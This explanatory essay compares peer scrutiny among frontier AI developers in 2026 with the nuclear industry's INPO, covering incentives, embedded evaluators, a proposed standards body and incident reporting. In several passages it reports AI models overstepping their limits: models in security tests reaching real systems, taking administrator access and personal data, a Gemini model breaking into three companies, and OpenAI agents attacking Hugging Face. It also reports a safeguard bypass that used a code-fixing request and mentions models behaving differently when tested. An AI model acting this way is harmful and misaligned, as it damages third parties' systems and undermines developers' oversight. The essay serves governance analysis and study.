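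Some developers also have a direct interest in a competitor's survival. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic, but they also own shares in it and each expect to sell it more than $100 billion of cloud computing. If Anthropic collapsed, these companies would lose a huge customer, and that loss could easily outweigh the business they took over from it. These financial ties would matter less after a limited accident, since Anthropic would still be paying its bills.

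### Three tests in 2026

In June 2026 researchers at Amazon got round a safeguard on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just launched. By Anthropic's account, reported by TechCentral, they did it by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. The Commerce Department put Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, under export controls, and Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide. It restored access two weeks later.

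This gave rivals an ideal chance to win business. Anthropic argued that less capable models from other companies could do the same thing, but the order applied only to Anthropic's models. Even so, its revenue for April to June appears to have more than doubled from the previous quarter, judging by its half-year total and the growth rate it reported for the next three months. Anthropic had other models to sell, and two weeks may be too short for a large customer to rebuild its software around a competitor's model.

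There are some signs that the suspension affected other developers. About a month later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models, and within a day the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed it. They had good reason to worry about being next. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that Washington could now use such an order against any lab that became inconvenient. But Hassabis had spent months discussing his plan with governments and other developers, so he must have started before the suspension.

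In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. The attack does not appear to have driven many customers to Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 per cent over the third quarter, and it struggled relative to OpenAI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He attributes this to people's dislike of several of Anthropic's Opus models, problems over how long Fable kept customers' data, and OpenAI's impressive new Astra model.

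So OpenAI seems to have gained ground in the same quarter as the attack. Customers may have cared more about which model worked best than about which company's agents had broken into other systems. This is evidence against the idea that a small incident sends a lot of business to competitors, but it doesn't show that the developers are hostages of each other. Revenue grew 45 per cent in three months, which suggests that any general loss of trust was small too.

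Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had reached real computer systems during security tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. A testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. An early version of one model found a stored password, gained administrator access to an outside system and got into someone's personal data. Anthropic first disclosed these incidents in late October, so they can't have affected what its customers did over the summer.

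The annual figures are more dramatic but less useful. According to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before. Much of the later year came before the incidents, and an industry growing this fast could lose a lot of potential business to public distrust without a noticeable fall.

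Share prices would be a better measure, as they were after Three Mile Island. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, more than OpenAI for the first time, but both companies were still private when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so there were no daily share prices to compare before and after. Google and Microsoft are publicly traded, but AI is only part of what they sell.

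Regulators have begun to treat the developers as a group. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack may not have prompted it. Khan's article is a clearer example of one company's accident affecting how people see the others. She cites the attack and "a series of similar breaches" as grounds for immediately holding AI executives in general accountable.

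### Why nobody wants to pause alone

A developer that delays a model to make it safer gives its rivals time to win its customers, even if nobody has an accident. Competition for customers therefore makes a company's own caution more expensive, and gives it less reason to care whether other developers are cautious.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The captured-business term would predict this, since a developer with a long lead can stop for a few months and keep most of its customers, while one with rivals close behind could lose them. The change is hard to reconcile with a strong sense of shared fate, because an unsafe model endangers the industry regardless of who is ahead.

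Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but thinks any wider slowdown must include the whole industry. Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to build better AI. A company that believes this will find it very hard to stop alone.

If every developer paused together, customers would have no better product to switch to. That could explain why companies endorse a joint slowdown but resist slowing down alone, even if they are sincere. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction. Amodei wrote in a sequel on 30 November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", which Congress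 had not yet done.

Developers sometimes stop on their own, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not giving up business to protect the others when they did. Anthropic delayed training its next model for about six weeks while it improved its protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Theft would hurt Anthropic first, so self-interest is enough to explain the delay. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack was a response to its own accident.

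Public shareholders may make such pauses rarer. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might consider a listed Anthropic too slow, even if it had been right to wait. A joint pause may also break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on these grounds, according to OpEdNews' *Big AI*, an opinion column. INPO's founders also worried about antitrust law, but they never proposed that utilities all produce less electricity.

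### Developers outside the group

Peer pressure has little effect on a developer that doesn't care what its peers think. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu are catching up with the leading American developers, and TechCentral reports that China's leading labs favour releasing their models openly. Zhipu's founder argues that broad access makes AI more secure, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

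An accident with one of these models could still hurt American developers. According to the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, a hacker allegedly used Chinese-developed models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers in South Korea, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell it. The case appears in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), another reprint from Axios. Many readers would probably remember it only as an AI attack on banks. Anthropic could make Claude Code refuse such requests, but it can't make DeepSeek refuse them.

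American utilities had a similar problem after Chernobyl, but they could send people to foreign reactors through WANO, because a reactor has a known location and an operator who may want help. A downloaded model can have thousands of users whom its developer has never met. American companies might also benefit from an accident with an open Chinese model if frightened customers moved to closed American ones, which would make the companies even less like hostages.

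New companies are a problem because a start-up with no profits has almost no spillover loss in the formula, but could capture a lot of business if an accident ruined an established company. It might share the industry's losses only after it had succeeded.

David Victor, a professor of public policy at UC San Diego, is more hopeful about the number of companies. In September 2026 he argued in the Los Angeles Times that a few companies control most of the frontier market, so a small group of big firms working in the United States could start policing itself and expand later. But he warns that waiting could make this harder, as more companies in more countries learn to build frontier models. Victor sits on INPO's advisory board, so he knows the institute well and may be inclined to favor it.

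### Do developers agree about the danger?

The utilities came to believe a serious accident could happen because they had just seen one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, most of them about weapons and international control. These works often note that AI's dangers have produced no consensus comparable to the one after Hiroshima, that software is hard to monitor, and that private companies dominate AI while governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because the differences show which nuclear policies wouldn't work for AI.

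Disagreement matters because how much each developer spends on preventing a catastrophe depends on how likely it thinks one is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone with that view does not need the threat of a falling share price to want to prevent a catastrophe. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

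But in an earlier paper, Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, a version of what economists call the winner's curse. At an auction where nobody knows what an object is worth, the highest bidder has often overestimated its value. Similarly, a developer that thinks AI is safer than it is will spend more on building it and less on precautions, and may get ahead. If that's right, the companies with the most influence over their peers would also be the least worried. Anthropic's rise is a partial counterexample, since it has been outspoken about its worries about AI throughout.

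### Would the government step in?

The threat of NRC intervention helped make INPO's pressure work. Victor writes that companies in finance, biotechnology and aviation also regulate themselves partly because they know the government might impose something worse. He thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government no longer seems able to intervene credibly, whoever is president. Sriram Krishnan, who was the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs. According to Axios, company executives agreed in October that regulation had no chance of passing at that point.

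The Fable 5 suspension might seem to prove Victor wrong, because it showed that the government can hurt an AI company. The government took two leading models off the market within days of their launch. It had also acted against Anthropic in February, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models and the Defense Department named the company a supply-chain risk, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports.

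But a backstop for peer pressure has to be more predictable than this. A utility knew that if it ignored INPO and let its plant deteriorate, the NRC might eventually close it. Anthropic said its negotiations over Fable 5 had no rules, protocol or playbook. A developer that can't tell what will trigger an order has less reason to expect that listening to its peers will protect it. And an order that removes one company's models while leaving similar ones on sale gives its competitors a chance to profit. Developers would have a stronger reason to police each other if they expected a serious accident to bring restrictions on all of them.

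TechCentral reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, said international standards bodies in finance worked because there were real penalties for not complying. With voluntary compliance, he said, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

### Small incidents and a catastrophe

Victor doubts that any incident so far is serious enough to inspire proper self-regulation. The events of 2026 fit that view. They resemble the limited accident in the table, except that both the spillover and the captured business seem to have been smaller. They are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a catastrophe, just as investors could not have learned from a stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 how they would react to a meltdown.

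Axios reported in October that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had privately been planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. Many people in the industry expected something like this within six to twelve months. OpenAI says its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it doesn't treat any of them as inevitable. Some security experts are sceptical. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet "far-fetched".

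If the Axios report is right, many AI executives already believe that one company's accident could turn the public against them all, which most utility executives learned only from Three Mile Island. This is an advantage over the nuclear industry of 1978. But their planning has focused on educating members of Congress and shaping the laws that would follow a disaster. Preparing for the backlash helps a company whoever causes the accident and doesn't drive away customers, while stopping a competitor from causing one is much harder and benefits everyone.

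A catastrophe could change these incentives quickly. The utilities founded INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island, and after a comparable AI disaster developers would probably find that they had much more to lose than to gain from each other's mistakes. But Three Mile Island released very little radiation, and the other reactors stayed in place while their owners decided how to respond. An AI accident big enough to bring rivals together might do far more damage, and developers couldn't switch off the model involved if anyone could download it.

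## How does peer scrutiny among AI developers compare with INPO?

AI developers have been more willing to let outsiders examine them than to let each other do so. INPO's teams borrow engineers from other utilities, while the people who now examine Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside come from nonprofits and small specialist companies. By early December 2026, this outside scrutiny had started at two companies. Most of INPO's other functions had either been promised but not started or had no counterpart among AI developers.

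### What developers tell each other

The nearest equivalent to INPO's exchange of operating experience is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed in March 2025. The members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. TechCentral describes xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the group.

Under the terms in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, members can share three kinds of information: weaknesses that let people bypass a model's safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. A company that receives such information may use it only for safety and security, for example to test its own models or block a known attack. The Forum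 says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at its members, but it gives no examples, so outsiders can't check the claim, as is often the case with INPO.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude often avoided factual mistakes by declining to answer, up to 70 per cent of the time in some tests.

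These were useful results, and neither company had much reason to flatter the other. But the testers saw only the models. They didn't see how the other company trained, monitored or decided to release them, and an INPO evaluation mostly examines practices like these. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains that a model can cause harm inside a company long before its release, and that much depends on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

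### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including to how it trains its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since interpreted this commitment quite differently.

In October, Anthropic began an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.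 Other evaluators work under tighter terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors, and whether anybody would notice.

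OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to and can withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

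INPO learns a lot by watching ordinary work and asking mechanics why they do it the way they do. Without the messages, an assessor who reads training records and interviews approved researchers will learn how OpenAI's safety process is supposed to work, but may not find out whether engineers skip part of it when a launch is close.

Even if an employee mentions this, Apollo may not be able to publish it. Under the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report a refusal to confirm, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised, which seems right.

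In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a cybersecurity company, says that the six-person team at Anthropic is too small to audit a frontier developer because it will spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents. But a team of six can put in more time than an INPO team. Twenty INPO evaluators who spend two weeks at a nuclear plant put in 40 person-weeks, while Apollo's six will put in about 100 at OpenAI. INPO's evaluators have an easier job, though. They know what a good plant looks like because INPO has inspected every plant in the country many times, and reactors change little between visits. Apollo's team is covering one type of risk, and it may have to work out some of its methods as it goes.

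### Who picks the inspectors?

David Victor, the INPO adviser, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that embedded evaluators would do a job similar to INPO's but lacked the necessary independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

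INPO would probably fail an accountant's test as well, since the utilities pay for it and many of its staff once served with the people they inspect. But a utility can't choose its own INPO team, and it risks its insurance if it leaves. OpenAI approves individual members of some of its assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones. In September, it also published its own guidance on what assessors should test, with four areas and seven principles. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That's reasonable, especially for security flaws, but it's less reasonable for each company to write the criteria for its own inspection.

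Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter test of independence, under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The test covers financial ties, but not friendships or Anthropic's freedom to choose a different evaluator next year.

METR has already tried something closer to INPO's approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. An evaluator that follows the same procedure at four companies can begin to compare them, which is much harder for four evaluators working under different terms at the same company.

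Unlike INPO's evaluators, the AI evaluators METR and Apollo can publish their results. If METR finds that Anthropic's monitoring is poor, customers and journalists should be able to read about it.

### The standards body and the White House accord

In July, Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. According to TechCentral, independent technical experts would hold most seats on the new body's board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

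OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By then, the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports. They had originally wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

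According to Li Jia's summary of the report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, the White House had considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The working group wants the new body to support testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The group hadn't decided whether the body should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's AI centre, which already tests some models.

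There was no public sign of a launch by early December. The utilities took about eight months to get from the first idea to a working INPO, so the delay alone is not strong evidence of failure, but the utilities had a presidential commission watching them.

The White House accord moved faster, and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, each company promised to monitor its models with robust internal controls, assign an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of directors oversee the results. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

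The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Townhall (2026) quotes Musk describing this as "generally grading each other's homework". The phrase describes INPO better than it describes the accord, because each company that signed the accord will hire somebody to evaluate its work and hasn't agreed to share the results with its rivals.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, so passing an audit may mean different things at different companies.

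### INPO's functions, one by one

In the table, "promised" means that companies or a government have announced something but haven't yet put it into practice.

| Function | At INPO | Among frontier AI developers, early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Performance objectives that apply to every plant | OpenAI has its own guidance for assessors; common standards await the new body | Promised |
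| On-site access | Teams visit every plant | METR at Anthropic; four assessors at OpenAI, on narrower terms | Present at two companies |
| Qualified peers | Staff on loan from other utilities | Qualified outsiders, but no staff from rival developers | Absent |
| Ratings | 1 to 5, at least until recently | No common grade | Absent |
| Disclosure among chief executives | Annual meeting that shows every plant's rating | Regular meetings about standards, with no agreement to compare results | Absent |
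| Insurance consequences | NEIL requires membership or equivalent oversight and uses the ratings to set prices | No industry insurer that relies on evaluations | Absent |
| Incident sharing | Compulsory reports with deadlines | Voluntary sharing among the Forum's six members | Present, but limited |
| Government backstop | The NRC can close a plant | No equivalent federal regulator; Australia plans one of its own | Absent in the US |

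Scrutiny of AI developers lacks most of the functions that give INPO its influence. METR may find a serious fault at Anthropic, but it can't show Amodei how he compares with Altman in front of the other chief executives, and no insurer will charge Anthropic more because of the finding.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more optimistic about what developers can do voluntarily. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and argue that industry groups can be important because they can use developers' own expertise. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two are for national regulators. The Peach Bottom case is a good reason to work on both sets of recommendations.

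The accord may give the American government a little more leverage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise. But nobody has said who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", what the penalty would be, or what would happen to a new developer that never signed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can punish a company, but usually long after an evaluator would have wanted help.

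Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would connect evaluators to the government more directly. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. This would be more predictable than the order that took Fable 5 off the market. It would also set a much higher bar than the NRC had to meet before closing Peach Bottom over sleeping control-room operators. The bill is an early draft and one of several competing proposals.

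Australia plans to go further. On 10 November its government announced plans for a regulator with "significant penalties", compulsory incident reports and independent evaluations, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The official review of an earlier incident, in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, also recommended exploring protections for companies that report near misses.

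### A break-in during a test

In May 2026 a Gemini model got into the computer systems of three companies during a test run by Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models. Google confirmed this only in September, after a press report.

Under INPO's rules, Google would have had to tell its peers much sooner. If it had learned of the break-ins on the last day of May, an urgent report would have been due by 8 June, and even a routine one, which has a 90-day deadline, by 29 August.

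To be useful to another developer, the report would need to explain what the model was asked to do, how it reached systems outside the test, when somebody noticed and what stopped it. It would also need to give the causes. "The test environment was connected to the internet" would be an inadequate explanation, just as "Valve malfunctions" was in 1977. Other developers would want to know who was supposed to check the connection, whether Google and Irregular had each assumed the other had checked it, and why nobody saw what the model was doing. These questions are examples, not findings about the case. Google would be responsible for the report even though Irregular ran the test, because INPO holds the operator responsible for work at its plant.

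If INPO considered the event serious enough, it would require every member to act, for example by confirming before each test that a model can't reach real systems.

A warning in June would have given OpenAI a good reason to check its own tests, though it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July, since OpenAI's agents may have escaped in a different way. Anthropic's models also reached real systems during security tests, so the problem was not limited to Google.

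Google may have privately told other members of the Frontier Model Forum about the break-ins. The members' information-sharing agreement covers dangerous cyber capabilities and model autonomy, so the break-ins seem to qualify. But sharing is voluntary, and nobody outside the Forum can check whether Google did it. The Forum wants sharing about near misses to stay voluntary and private. It argues that companies would share less if sharing a minor event automatically triggered a duty to report it to the government.

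This argument has some merit, but nuclear operators must file public reports of significant events with the NRC as well as share them through INPO. An INPO-style report alone would have warned Google's rivals in June, but the public would still have had to find out from the press.

### Could rivals inspect each other?

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle to peer scrutiny among AI developers than they were among nuclear utilities. Engineers who saw a better way to organise maintenance while visiting another utility were supposed to take it home to their own. If a visiting AI engineer did the same with a better way to train a model, the host might lose its lead.

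Companies can reduce the danger by using outsiders instead of rivals, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Anthropic keeps its model architecture off limits, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and a cooling-off period. But a person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information a company considers vital intellectual property can also be relevant to the model's risks. For example, the way a company rewards a model during training might be valuable to a competitor and also cause the model to misbehave.

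INPO's members were reluctant to be scrutinized, but they let it see almost everything because it published almost none of it. AI evaluators want to publish their findings, so companies have more reason to hide things from them. Before Anthropic settled its terms with METR, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what reviewers could say. One possible compromise is to give a full report to a small group of trusted readers and publish a shorter version with the redactions marked.

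Qualified staff are also scarce. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they spent only six days on site and had AI agents do much of the analysis. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Victor accepts that few AI developers will lend their best people the way utilities lend theirs to INPO. He thinks enough top engineers are worried about AI to staff a separate organisation if it pays them well. That seems feasible, since there are few frontier developers. But many of those engineers will have worked at the companies and have friends there, which is what Gyges dislikes about METR. INPO accepted the same trade-off when it hired Rickover's veterans.

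Antitrust law is a problem mainly when competitors agree to do less business. Four customers have sued over an alleged agreement to hold back AI products. The Frontier Model Forum has designed its information sharing to comply with antitrust law. An agreement about how to test models safely should be easier to defend than one about when to release them. Government oversight would probably help, so the three companies may have taken on more legal risk by deciding to start their standards body without it.

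Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, makes a broader complaint, accusing the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Taha quotes him in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* as saying that the dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect, and that AI does need guardrails. Consistent with this, Cohere later signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, and so agreed to some independent testing of its models, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

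Hassabis's plan would exempt start-ups and give open-source developers a voice on the largely independent board. Both provisions would help if the final version keeps them. Li Jia reports that the working group hadn't settled the membership rules, and that some people in the industry fear the body will make it hard for open-source developers to take part in setting standards. Developers of open models also have less control over how people use their models, so a standard that suits Anthropic could be impossible for them to meet. So Gomez has good reason to want a seat before the three companies finish the first draft.

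Finally, any criteria may soon be out of date. An INPO evaluator can still use much of what he learned ten years ago, but a test that was hard for an AI model in January may be useless by December. The best response is to write criteria for the company more than for the model. An evaluator can ask whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model, whether engineers can stop a training run, and how quickly managers respond to a warning. These questions don't depend on which model is newest. INPO's objectives work in a similar way. But applying such criteria takes experience, and an evaluator can't call a company's monitoring poor with much confidence until he has seen how several others do it.
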